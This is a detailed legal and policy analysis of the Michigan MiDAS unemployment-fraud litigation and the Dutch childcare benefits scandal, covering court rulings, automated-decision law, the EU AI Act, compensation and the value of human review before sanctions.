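In January 2019, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, let the due process claim go ahead in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). The claimants said that MiDAS ended people's benefits immediately, and that the UIA seized wages and tax refunds without adequate notice or a hearing. The judges had to assume at that stage that this account was true, and they held that such conduct would violate rights the Supreme Court had established decades earlier in *Goldberg* and in a 1969 case about garnishment.

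The officials argued that no earlier case had concerned a computer system like this one. The judges answered that, under that reasoning, officials could escape liability for any violation by using new technology to commit it. They also refused to let the officials blame the software, writing that "MiDAS did not create itself". They considered a later appeal insufficient because the UIA was following its normal procedure and could have offered a hearing first.

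The 2019 ruling relied on the 93 percent error rate, but a much lower rate would still have shown a serious risk of wrongly taking people's money.

The judges dismissed the other constitutional claims. The plaintiffs had not shown that officials singled them out, and earlier rulings did not clearly prevent a state from seizing assets without a warrant if the seizure did not invade anyone's privacy.

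### Cahoo: what the evidence changed

In March 2021, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed Hyon Pak's claim after finding that he had suffered no constitutional injury. It also dismissed three UIA managers from the case. That left two senior officials as defendants, the former director Sharon Moffet-Massey and the lawyer Stephen Geskey, who appealed again. By 2023, only four plaintiffs remained in the appeal.

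This time the defendants won. According to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the evidence showed that none of the four claimants was drawing benefits when the UIA found them guilty of fraud. They lost money or were refused new benefits only months or years later. By then the agency had sent each of them a questionnaire and two notices, and each had been given 30 days to appeal. The majority concluded that *Goldberg*, which concerned people who lost their current income, did not clearly apply.

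The judges decided only that no earlier case had made it clear that these forms were inadequate, not whether the forms were constitutional. They also called MiDAS hard to defend as policy and thought it made no sense for a computer program to make findings about intent. But the lower court had linked the two officials only to the wording of the forms, not to auto-adjudication or how the UIA delivered its notices.

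That limit mattered most for returned mail. The majority accepted that the Supreme Court had already required officials to take further reasonable steps when an important notice came back undelivered. This was probably the plaintiffs' best argument, since the UIA had not followed up on letters to Kristen Mendyk and Michelle Davison. But nobody had produced evidence that Moffet-Massey or Geskey was responsible for that failure.

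One judge dissented on immunity. In her view, the plaintiffs lost their rights when the UIA issued the fraud determination, because it disqualified them from benefits and imposed a debt. She counted only the questionnaire as a chance to respond, because nothing else came before the determination. She thought a jury should decide whether the questionnaire was good enough and whether the two officials were to blame.

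The dissent explains how little a claimant could achieve by answering, because the result depended only on the question that asked why the claimant had felt entitled to benefits:

| Answer | Result |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money" | Fraud |
| Someone else had certified for the claimant or filed the claim | Fraud |
| Claimant had not yet been paid, had reported net instead of gross pay, had misunderstood the reporting rules, or thought the employer reported the earnings | Overpayment by mistake |
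| "Other" | Case left the automated process |
| No reply within ten days | Fraud |

Claimants could also write an explanation on the form, but according to the dissent, the explanation made no difference unless they had chosen "Other". The majority treated the space for an explanation as part of the protection the UIA had offered.

The majority and the dissent also disagreed about the appeal. The majority cited an earlier case in which the court had approved notices that might have been misleading, partly because people could phone for more information. The UIA's letters also gave a phone number, but the dissent cited an audit finding that staff had left more than 90 percent of the calls unanswered.

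Under the ruling, the process required before a "deprivation", the legal term for the loss of property, can be much weaker than prior approval. By the majority's reasoning, the state may have done enough if people could appeal before it took their money, even if nobody had examined their cases before finding them guilty of fraud. The chance to appeal does little for someone who never receives the notice, though it protects someone who reads it and knows how to respond.

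### Bauserman: when the time to sue begins

Grant Bauserman sued in state court. In October 2014 the UIA had asked about unreported earnings, and both he and his former employer, Eaton Aeroquip, replied that he had not worked there while drawing benefits. The agency nevertheless found him guilty of fraud that December and demanded $19,910. He appealed the next day and later sent letters from Eaton explaining that a payment in 2014 was for work done in 2013. In June 2015 the UIA took his tax refunds anyway. He had appealed the fraud notice but not the separate overpayment notice, which may be why collection went ahead.

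Michigan law gave people six months to sue a state agency for this kind of loss. The state's Court of Appeals counted the six months from the original notices, which would have made all three named plaintiffs too late. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019), the Michigan Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the period began with the first seizure of property.

| Plaintiff | Fraud finding | First seizure | Joined the lawsuit | In time? |
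|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant Bauserman | December 2014 | June 2015 | September 2015 | Yes |
| Teddy Broe | July 2014 | May 2015 | October 2015 | Yes |
| Karl Williams | June 2012 | By May 2014 | October 2015 | No |

Under the Court of Appeals' rule, people who never saw the notice could have lost the right to sue before the UIA took any money from them. The Supreme Court's rule avoided that result but still excluded people whose money the agency had taken early. Bauserman filed the case in September 2015, so anyone whose first loss came before about March of that year was probably too late. Few people outside the agency knew about the wider problem then.

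The UIA issued its fraud finding against Williams more than a year before MiDAS went into service. His case shows that the agency was already issuing fraud findings that claimants disputed, and that it did not need the new system for garnishment.

The 2019 ruling in Bauserman's case and the 2023 federal ruling in Cahoo's case both treated the seizure, not the fraud notice, as the moment claimants lost property. This gave claimants more time to sue in Bauserman's case, but it helped the officials in Cahoo's because the notices and the offer of an appeal then counted as protection before the loss.

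### Bauserman: whether the state must pay damages

The UIA also argued that people could not claim damages from the state for a violation of its constitution. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*. It held that people can claim damages unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. A remedy is adequate only if it protects the right at least as well as a lawsuit would.

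Neither exception applied. The state's unemployment law let people appeal a decision about their benefits, but Bauserman and the others were challenging how the UIA had used MiDAS to take their property. Bauserman and Broe could still seek damages even though the agency had already returned their money.

Justice David Viviano and one colleague objected that only the legislature could create a right to damages. They also called the majority's test vague, since a remedy would be adequate only if it matched what the judges would have designed. A third dissenter, Justice Elizabeth Clement, would have kept an older test that weighed several factors, and would have refused damages under it. These objections concern who should decide when the state pays, not whether the UIA acted properly.

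The decision mattered because federal law offered few ways to get compensation. In *Zynda* the Eleventh Amendment protected the state's money, and in *Cahoo* qualified immunity protected the two supervisors. The US Supreme Court had also just made it much harder to claim damages directly under the federal constitution, as the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) points out.

The Michigan court had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the UIA had violated their rights. The case ended in a settlement, which Judge Douglas Shapiro approved in January 2024. He congratulated the lawyers on getting full compensation for everyone they could represent "given the limitations" set by the Supreme Court, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

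### The Dutch duty to hear people first

The Dutch General Administrative Law Act also requires authorities to hear people before certain decisions. Under section 4:7, an authority that plans to reject an application because its facts differ from the applicant's must first let the applicant respond. Under section 4:8, people who have not applied for anything must have a chance to respond if they are likely to object to the decision and the authority is relying on information about them from someone else. A written reply can be enough.

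Section 4:12 lets the authority skip this step for financial decisions if the person can object afterwards and the objection can fully undo the harm. The court in *Mathews* also gave weight to the possibility of paying missing benefits later. A small mistake may do little harm if the office repays the money within weeks.

The exception fits the CAF 11 case badly. The Benefits office could repay an allowance, but it could not give back a childcare place or a job that a parent had given up in the meantime. Some parents waited more than two years for an answer to their objections. The office also relied on information from inspectors when it decided to stop the allowances, and section 4:8 is meant for that kind of case.

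The office argued that parents might have forged documents if warned. That defence better fits the exception in section 4:11, which lets an authority skip the hearing if advance notice would defeat the purpose of the decision. But the National Ombudsman had rejected the forgery argument, and the office had also broken the more specific procedure for benefits.

A hearing would have helped parents whose papers were complete or who could easily supply a missing one. It would have done much less for a parent who really had a €500 gap in payments, because under the all-or-nothing rule an official could still reclaim the whole year's allowance.

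### Which newer rules would have covered which scheme?

Lawmakers and officials have since added several rules. The table treats each rule as if it had applied to both schemes, to show what kind of mistake the rule addresses.

| Rule | Start | MiDAS fraud findings | Dutch group investigations | Dutch risk classification model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal guidance: staff decide on fraud after the claimant can respond | 2015 | Yes | Only the chance to respond | No |
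| Michigan: no sanctions based only on a computer-identified discrepancy | Act of 2016 | Yes | No | No |
| EU data protection law: limits on solely automated decisions | 2018 | Probably | No | Probably not |
| Dutch law: proportionate allowances and clawbacks | 2019 in court, later in statute | Only the size of the debt | Only the size of the debt | Only the effects of a later check |
| EU AI Act: human oversight of AI used for public benefits | December 2027 | Probably not | No | Yes |

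### Michigan and federal law

The federal rules became explicit only after Michigan had used auto-adjudication for almost two years. In its September 2015 warning to Moffet-Massey, the U.S. Department of Labor also told her that before every fraud determination, the agency had to complete an investigation and give the claimant a chance to rebut the allegations. The department sent its letter to all states in October. In November it reported that the UIA's practices had violated the Social Security Act in six ways, including by using questionnaires and fraud notices that did not clearly state why the agency suspected the claimant.

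Moffet-Massey may have been right that the detailed federal manuals did not limit auto-adjudication. But that excuses the questionnaire less than it excuses auto-adjudication, because the duty to tell people what they are accused of existed long before the technology.

Michigan's own ban began as a bill that Representative Roger Victory introduced in October 2015, two months after the shutdown. According to MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* (2015), it prohibits sanctions against claimants or employers based on a computer-identified discrepancy unless someone at the agency has examined evidence of a wilful or intentional violation. The Michigan Legislature's *MI HB4982* (2016) records that the bill had support from both parties and became law at the end of 2016. In 2018, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described it as a ban on fraud determinations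 based solely on such discrepancies.

Of the newer rules, this one most directly addresses what MiDAS did. The requirement to examine evidence of intent is especially important because, without it, the UIA might have argued that a default finding did not rest solely on a discrepancy, since it also rested on the claimant's failure to reply. But the ban applies to sanctions for intentional violations. An ordinary overpayment decision, with no penalty, needs no evidence of intent, so income spreading could still have produced wrong clawbacks if other rules had allowed it.

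In July 2021, the Michigan Supreme Court strengthened another protection, the right to protest a decision to the agency itself. *Department of Licensing and Regulatory Affairs/Unemployment Insurance Agency v Lucente* (2021) concerned two claimants whom the UIA had accused of fraud. The agency had begun with a "redetermination", or revised decision, although it had never issued a first decision on the fraud. Claimants can protest a first decision to the agency, but must take a redetermination to a judge. The UIA argued that a hearing before a judge was protection enough. The Michigan Court of Appeals (2022) later summarised the ruling as holding that the agency could not ignore the right to protest just because other procedures were available. Bauserman and Broe had also received notices of redetermination.

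The UIA can still recover overpayments from benefits, wages or tax refunds under the version of the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act* that took effect on 17 July 2026. In 2025, legislators introduced another group of bills that would require more due process and human review in fraud cases and make it easier to cancel overpayment debts, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 5392* (2025).

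### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A government can authorise such decisions by law, but must protect people's rights and interests. An older EU directive already contained a similar rule when the Dutch office built its model in 2013.

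European regulators do not accept token human involvement as a way around Article 22. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the result. An overnight fraud determination by MiDAS would therefore almost certainly count as solely automated. A decision by an employee who had to follow the logic tree might also count.

Dutch law may also prohibit an automated system that infers dishonesty from a missing reply. Public bodies can automate some decisions that they need to make for a public task, provided that they protect the people affected and do not use profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example their reliability or behaviour. A system that calculates a benefit from a known income can meet these conditions, but one that infers dishonesty from a missing reply would probably count as profiling, and it would also lack proper safeguards.

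Article 22 fits the Dutch affair poorly. It did not apply to the group investigations because officials made the decisions, even if they knew little about each parent. The risk classification model did use profiling, but officials decided what to do with the applications it selected.

A later judgment makes the model's legal position less clear. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay a loan. The court held that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies on it heavily when deciding whether to offer a contract. The Dutch score probably did not determine the outcome strongly enough to meet this test, because officials did not see it and could approve a selected application without further investigation. A parent could still argue that the score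 decided who had to wait months for a first payment. The Dutch Data Protection Authority had condemned the model for a different reason, its use of nationality data.

### Proportionality in Dutch law

The Dutch reforms dealt more directly with the cause of the largest debts. The Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019. In 2020, legislators added to the benefits law the hardship clause that the cabinet had declined to include 15 years earlier. Changes in 2021 explicitly allowed the Benefits office to award part of a childcare allowance and to reduce disproportionate clawbacks. The parent with the €500 gap should now have to repay about €417 instead of the whole allowance.

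The Council of State also changed how it reviews other government decisions. In February 2022, it ruled that where an authority has some freedom to decide, judges may ask whether a measure is suitable, necessary and reasonable in its effects on the person. In March 2023, it ruled that if an act of parliament leaves the authority no choice, judges can depart from the act only in special circumstances that parliament did not take into account. A deliberately harsh rule in a future benefits law could therefore still bind the courts, much as judges believed the old law did.

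The duty to hear people before a decision has changed less. The exception for financial decisions was still in the General Administrative Law Act in January 2024, when the government published a draft bill to strengthen the act's safeguards, including proportionality and the duty to hear people. A stronger hearing duty would have helped the CAF 11 parents more than any of the rules on automated decisions, because it would have applied whether an official or a computer stopped their allowance.

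### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. Article 14 requires effective human oversight of these systems. The people overseeing one must understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and be able to disregard its output or stop it.

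The EU AI Act would cover the Dutch model. The act exempts some systems that only prepare a human decision, but not those that profile people. Officials at the Benefits office could disregard a high score, but they could not see the score or find out what had caused it, so they would have struggled to oversee the model as Article 14 requires. The authority would also have to assess the model's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

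MiDAS would probably fall outside the act, even though it made far more of the decisions. The act defines AI as systems that infer how to produce their output, and the definition is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, such as the UIA's logic trees. The separate fraud detection software from SAS might qualify, depending on how it identified suspicious claims.

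Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, either. An authority could comply by having a supervisor who monitors the system and can intervene, so a benefit decision might still take effect before anyone has examined the case.

The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, unless they change the design significantly before then.

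## What harm was done, and how much has been repaired?

Michigan returned the money it had taken from people wrongly accused of fraud, and about 3,000 of them later shared $20 million in compensation. The Dutch government has compensated some 44,000 parents, and the budget for its recovery operation is approaching €12 billion. But in late 2026 about 16,000 parents were still waiting for a decision on further damages, and a newspaper had reported that at least 20,000 of the people compensated were not victims.

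### What people in Michigan lost

Seized wages and tax refunds are the best-documented losses because the UIA recorded what it took. After its 2017 review, the agency owed $20.8 million in refunds, an average of about $520 for each of the nearly 40,000 people whose fraud findings it reversed. By comparison, it had charged Patti Jo Cahoo $35,475 and Kristen Mendyk $32,748. Most of the accused had probably paid little or none of the debt when the agency withdrew its demands.

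Even an unpaid debt could harm people. Carr describes people who could not get a mortgage or sign a lease and were still failing credit checks years later. Others lost their homes to foreclosure or had their vehicles repossessed. Michigan Public reported in January 2023 that Michael Pitt, a lawyer for claimants in the state lawsuit, also listed bankruptcy and eviction among the losses the settlement would cover. These accounts show what kinds of harm people suffered but not how many people suffered each one.

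Claimants have also described harm that doesn't appear in records of the money seized. One claimant, named Vela, told Michigan Public about working 12-hour days on almost no sleep after the state began taking money.

Bankruptcy is harder to attribute to the UIA. Three of the five claimants in Cahoo's lawsuit went bankrupt, but people who have recently lost a job are more likely to do so anyway. A researcher would have to compare accused claimants with other unemployed people from the same years to isolate the agency's effect. The link is fairly direct in Cahoo's case, since her lawyer raised the possibility of bankruptcy over what she might owe the agency.

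### What Michigan paid

Michigan began with refunds, which averaged about $2,100 for the 2,571 people repaid by December 2016. In 2019 the state was still trying to find some of the others entitled to a refund. Many recipients spent the money on legal fees from fighting the accusation, according to Carr, so a full refund could still leave them worse off than before.

For seven years, the state resisted paying anything beyond refunds. Michigan Public pointed out that Attorney General Dana Nessel called the agency's conduct an "egregious act" in her 2018 campaign, but then appealed to the Michigan Supreme Court to avoid paying damages. After the state lost in July 2022, legislators set aside $20 million. The Michigan Attorney General (2022) announced the settlement that October and described it as fair compensation for people "falsely accused by their government".

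Judge Douglas Shapiro gave the settlement final approval on 29 January 2024, after hearing from one woman who objected because her claim had been denied, according to MIRS. The money went to just over 3,000 people, Bridge Michigan reported, or roughly one in thirteen of those whose fraud findings the UIA had reversed. Most of the others could not take part, either because they had lost their property too early to meet the six-month deadline for suing or because they had lost none.

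The average award was about $6,700 before legal fees. Carr writes that class members would receive more than 100 percent of what the UIA had falsely claimed they owed, which is hard to reconcile with that average. The agency had demanded $19,910 from the lead plaintiff, Grant Bauserman, almost three times the average award. The percentage more likely refers to the money the agency had seized.

Four of the five claimants in Cahoo's federal lawsuit settled separately with the remaining defendants, the contractors FAST and CSG, for $180,000 while the state settlement was still waiting for its fairness hearing. InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K* reports that lawyers for both companies said they would clearly have won at trial. FAST's lawyers added that the claimants had conceded the company was not responsible for any of the alleged harm.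 The payment therefore does not establish that the contractors were at fault.

| Payment | People | Total | Average before legal fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds by December 2016 | 2,571 | $5.4 million | about $2,100 |
| All refunds owed after the 2017 review | Not known | $20.8 million | Not known |
| State settlement, approved January 2024 | about 3,000 | $20 million | about $6,700 |
| Settlement with FAST and CSG | 4 | $180,000 | $45,000 |

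The four federal claimants did better than most. The UIA had demanded about $99,500 from them in total, including repayment of benefits, and they received about 1.8 times that amount. That ratio is generous only if the UIA never collected most of the debt and the claimants' lawyers took a modest share.

MiDAS could turn an unanswered questionnaire into a collectable debt in about 40 days, but Bauserman's lawsuit took more than eight years to produce a payment. The state had taken his tax refunds three months before he sued. Michigan's refunds and settlements totaled about $41 million, less than the $78 million that a replacement for the computer system would cost, according to Bridge Michigan.

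### What Dutch families lost

About 69,500 Dutch parents applied for compensation, and 44,000 received it. These figures count applications and official decisions, so they do not show how many families lost a home. The label "victim" covers both parents who repaid a few thousand euros and parents who were ruined.

On 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague published its ruling in one of the worst cases. A mother had received childcare allowance for eleven years. *Rechter oordeelt* (van Arendonk, 2026) reports that the Benefits office reclaimed or withheld a total of more than €200,000 for eight of those years, and that she lost her home twice.

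The court described a snowball effect. The office demanded old allowances back and deducted part of the debt from the family's new childcare allowance and from its rent, healthcare and child benefits. The family then had less to live on while further demands arrived. The mother eventually received almost €200,000 in compensation, roughly what the office had taken. It came years too late for her to keep either home, and she had to use all of it to pay off debts.

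NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) also lists divorces and children removed from their parents among the consequences. Parents have reported illness too. The cause of all of these is hard to establish, because illness and divorce can lead to debt as well as result from it.

### Children placed in care

The most serious harm attributed to the Dutch scandal is that some children were taken from their parents. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,000 children of affected parents who were placed in care between 2015 and 2020. That figure does not show whether having to repay benefits led to the placements.

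In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared families affected by the childcare benefits scandal with similar families who were not, and found no general increase in child protection measures that it could attribute to the scandal. It chose similar families because a comparison with the general population would exaggerate the effect. The Benefits office was more likely to scrutinize single parents and people on low incomes, and such families may also have more contact with child protection services for other reasons.

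This is evidence against a large average effect, but it cannot rule out that debt was decisive in particular families. Matching can also account only for circumstances in official records, so two matched families may have the same income and number of children but differ in whether grandparents can help. The study also had to rely on the government's list of recognised victims, and any mistakes in that list would have made an effect harder to detect.

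Finding out what happened in a single family requires reading its child protection file and establishing what the judge knew about the debts, and even then the answer may be unclear. In the Hague case, where the children stayed at the centre of a long lawsuit, the court saw signs that other problems in the family had also harmed them.

### The State's liability to the children

The three children in that case had each received €6,000 or €8,000 under the *Kindregeling*, a scheme that pays fixed, age-based amounts to children of affected parents. They sued for the rest of their losses. The State replied that it had accepted liability only towards their mother and that they had already received money under the scheme.

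The court agreed with part of this, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. The rules on childcare allowance protect the parent who applies for it, so breaking them does not automatically make the State liable to the children. But the court found that the State had also broken an unwritten duty of care towards the children. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires authorities to consider a child's interests in decisions that affect the child. These children depended on the family's income, and the State could have foreseen that reclaiming such large sums for eight years would cause serious hardship.

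The judges called the case exceptional, even within the affair, and warned that other children could not assume the State was liable to them. A child whose parent had to make a single repayment of €10,000 would have a much weaker claim. The court did not set compensation because it lacked the information to determine what damage the clawbacks had caused. It will hold a hearing to plan the next steps and has urged both sides to settle.

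The office's first demand concerned the mother's 2007 allowance. Almost two decades later, nobody had determined what the children were owed. On 3 December, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about this ruling and another that the Council of State issued the same day (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

### How the Dutch recovery operation works

Parents could apply for compensation until the end of 2023. The recovery organisation first made a quick check, and a parent who passed received €30,000 regardless of the size of the clawback. It then reviewed the parent's history in an individual assessment (*integrale beoordeling*) to establish whether more was due. A parent who failed the first check could still be recognised at this second stage, according to a progress report published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publications service.

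The flat €30,000 payment got money to people quickly but matched their losses poorly. It is about three times the direct loss of the invented parent whose clawback was about €9,583 too high, which leaves the rest to cover interest, stress and lost opportunities. The same payment would have covered less than a sixth of what the office took from the mother in The Hague.

The first check also missed many people. In March 2026, the government said it had initially turned down 14,805 parents whom it later recognised, according to answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament. That is about a third of everyone compensated. Some of those parents waited years for a decision that others received almost at once.

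Alongside the compensation, the government cancelled debts to public bodies and took over many overdue private debts, since creditors would otherwise have claimed much of the €30,000. Nearly all the individual assessments and debt relief applications were complete by early 2026, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), a progress report to parliament. Separate arrangements cover former partners and surviving relatives. Municipalities help with matters such as housing and work, and a bill sent to parliament in October 2026 would set clearer steps and deadlines for that help and give parents living abroad the same terms, according to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026).

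Parents whose losses exceeded their compensation could also claim further damages, for example for a lost home or job, but this part of the process has stalled. In January 2025, an advisory committee recommended reducing the number of procedures to two, both using the same list of fixed amounts for each type of damage. The cabinet accepted the advice, according to a letter from the state secretary published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house.

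| | SGH | MijnHerstel |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A foundation set up by Princess Laurentien | The Ministry of Finance |
| What the parent does | Tells their story, from which the foundation works out the damages | Enters the losses in an online portal |
| Time to an offer | About three months | From about one month |
| Wait before starting | Up to 180 days | None |
| Share of parents choosing it | About four in five | About one in five |

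The 180-day figure comes from a report in the newspaper *Trouw*, which the MP Moinat cited in questions to the government (*De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). The rest of the comparison comes from Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

The ministry had hoped more parents would use its faster portal. The portal and SGH apply the same principles, so parents who choose SGH gain little financially by waiting. They may want a person to hear what happened to them, or may not trust another form from the ministry that wronged them.

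### The queue in late 2026

The cabinet wants every parent entitled to further damages to have an offer by the end of 2027. In September 2026, SGH was completing about 300 cases a month and needed to complete at least 675 to meet that target. At 675 a month, the foundation would finish about 10,100 cases between October 2026 and December 2027, but at 300 a month it would need until the middle of 2029.

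Sandra Palmen, the former legal adviser whose 2017 memo recommended compensating the CAF 11 parents, is now the state secretary responsible for the operation. She has set up a taskforce to increase SGH's capacity and warned that further delay would be disastrous, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Other problems were that about 1,000 parents had registered with the foundation but taken no further step, and that some lawyers were handling so many files that their backlogs held up cases. In October, MPs complained that they still saw no concrete action, according to Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

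The courts have not been able to speed up decisions on compensation either. If a Dutch authority misses a legal deadline, a judge can order it to decide and make it pay the applicant for each day of further delay. In June 2026, the Council of State suspended these payments for late decisions on applications for further damages. Two district courts disagreed and continued to impose them, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026).

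Of the roughly 16,000 applications awaiting a decision, the Benefits office had been working on only 2,770 in mid-August, and it could not tell the Council of State how long an application usually took. A new procedure for complicated losses had opened in late September, but its design was still unclear. On 2 December, the Council therefore confirmed that it would keep ordering the office to decide within two weeks, the period in the law, while admitting that this was unrealistic.

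The court also ruled that, until 3 June 2027, the office would owe nothing for missing that deadline, because the payments would certainly not speed up its work and could slow it down. Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026), the court's own summary, concedes that this is in tension with parents' right to effective legal protection. The practical reasoning is probably correct, since a fine cannot create trained staff. Still, the exemption contrasts sharply with the all-or-nothing rule that parents once faced.

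When parents object to a decision they have already received, the office gets an extra 60 weeks to answer. If it still has not answered by then, it owes €100 a day, up to €15,000.

### Did 20,000 people receive compensation by mistake?

An investigation by the newspaper *NRC*, summarised by NL Times on 15 June 2026, found that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated were not victims of the affair. Each had received at least €30,000, so these payments total at least €600 million. *NRC* relied on seven people closely involved in the compensation operation and on internal emails and memos.

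The finding depends on what the government called "stop letters". The government had decided that the Benefits office had treated parents with bias if it stopped their allowance without first sending them one, because they had no chance to prove their claim. Many parents said they had received no letter. The recovery organisation generally believed them and recognised them as victims on that basis.

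But the office had kept a record of its letters, and officials had warned from the start that the record showed letters to many of these parents. According to *NRC*'s sources, successive state secretaries knew about the record and prevented claims assessors from using it. They and senior officials feared being accused of treating citizens unfairly again. Government auditors later checked the record and found it accurate. Their report reached parliament on 6 February 2026, according to a government letter published by 1848.nl.

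The ministry did not explicitly deny the finding. It replied that a well-founded conclusion about the number would require reassessing every file. It also said that the record was widely assumed to be incomplete when the operation began, so the government had chosen to prioritize the parents' own accounts.

That choice was easier to defend in 2020 than later. The tax administration had withheld documents from courts and given parliament a wrong date, so there were good reasons to distrust its records. But that distrust was a reason to check the records, and the government made payments for years before auditors did.

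The tax administration had reclaimed tens of thousands of euros in childcare allowance for 2006 to 2009 from one such family, and the recovery operation later paid the family more than €690,000. Two of the children, by then adults, sued for more. The Midden-Nederland district court concluded that, "with the knowledge of now", the tax administration had not treated the family with bias, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026), which summarises *NRC*'s coverage.

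According to the record, the office repeatedly asked the mother for proof between 2007 and 2009. In the last two disputed years, she received almost €50,000 without proof, in the office's view, that the children had attended childcare. She never objected and repaid the debt over eight years. Welingelichte Kringen says she apparently considered the demand reasonable, but many people who had been wronged did not object either, so her silence is much weaker evidence that the demand was reasonable than the office's letters asking for proof. The children's lawyer called the court's reasoning too simple and said an appeal was likely.

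*NRC*'s finding undermines the reason the government gave for paying the 20,000 parents, but it does not show that they suffered no injustice. A parent could have received a letter and answered it, yet still lost the allowance under the all-or-nothing rule or never learned which documents were missing, as in CAF 11. Some of the 20,000 might also have qualified for compensation on another ground, such as a wrongly applied intent or gross negligence label.

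### How much evidence was left?

Evidence of the stop letters survived, but officials did not use it. A record of outgoing mail can show that the office wrote to a parent, but not that the letter arrived or that the parent understood it. The UIA also had records of notices it had sent to old addresses.

Other evidence probably could not be recovered by the time anyone looked. Reviewers in the 2020s had to decide whether a child had attended childcare in 2008, after parents had thrown away receipts and at least one of the agencies had gone bankrupt. An official who asked in 2009 could have phoned the childminder. Fixed amounts for each type of damage are partly a response to this difficulty, since they mean parents don't have to document losses that may be 15 years old. They also make it harder to distinguish large losses from small ones.

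Welingelichte Kringen has reported the sudden discovery of 64 million files at the Dutch tax administration, but that total does not show how many concern affected parents.

Michigan's review probably cleared some dishonest claimants too, because the UIA often reversed findings without establishing what the person had intended. These mistakes were much less expensive than in the Netherlands, because Michigan only refunded money the agency had never been entitled to take without proof. The Dutch government paid compensation on top of the original loss, so each wrong decision in a parent's favour cost at least €30,000.

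Missing evidence could count against parents as well. The second ruling of 25 November 2026 concerned a woman who suspected that officials had wrongly labelled her debt as the result of intent or gross negligence. She asked for the compensation available to parents who had been wrongly labelled in this way. The Benefits office refused because it found no sign of the label in its systems. She argued that she could not check this.

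An empty file is ambiguous. Officials may never have applied the label, they may have failed to record it, or the record may since have disappeared. Staff had to demonstrate to the judges how they searched several separate systems, and the office had changed its search method over the years, most recently in March 2026. Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026) sets out what the office must now provide when it refuses a claim:

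| What the debt collection file contains | What the office must provide |
|---|---|
| A refusal of an affordable repayment plan for some other reason | The documents about that refusal |
| No request for such a plan, but a standard repayment plan | The documents about the standard plan |
| Nothing about any plan | An account of how and where staff searched, and a reply to what the parent says about the missing information |

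The last row matters most to parents whose records are gone. The office can no longer just tell them that it found no label, but the ruling does not require it to pay whenever a file is empty. The office has ten weeks, until early February 2027, to reinvestigate the woman's case and make a new decision.

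## Would a human check before the sanction have caught the errors, and at what cost?

An examiner who was free to reject MiDAS's findings would probably have exposed the problem in an afternoon. In the Netherlands, reading each file would have kept many parents out of the group investigations. But it would have prevented few of the full clawbacks, because officials would still have applied the all-or-nothing rule.

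### What each month of delay cost

The UIA's first review covered about 22,000 automated findings from 22 months, and the agency reversed 93 percent of them. MiDAS therefore issued about 1,000 of these findings a month, of which about 930 were wrong. Including every finding the agency later reversed raises the number of wrong findings to about 2,000 a month.

About 15 months passed between the first warning from a judge about a "glitch" and the shutdown. If the UIA issued wrong automated findings at a steady pace, it issued about 14,000 in that time, or 30,000 on the wider count.

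The harm in the CAF 11 case came from a single decision about some 300 parents. But the Benefits office had more than two months between making that decision and stopping the first allowances, which was long enough to ask for documents and read them.

### How many cases a reviewer needed to see

Suppose a reviewer examines *n* findings chosen at random. Let *e* be the share of findings that are wrong, and *d* the chance that the reviewer recognises a wrong finding on seeing it. Each case then has a chance of *e* × *d* of revealing an error, and the chance that the sample reveals at least one is

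1 − (1 − *e* × *d*)ⁿ

The table shows the number of cases needed for a 95 percent chance. The last column shows a hypothetical system that is wrong one time in twenty.

| Chance of recognising an error (*d*) | Automated MiDAS findings (*e* = 0.93) | MiDAS findings involving staff (*e* = 0.44) | Invented system (*e* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 13 | 119 |
| 0.1 | 31 | 67 | 598 |
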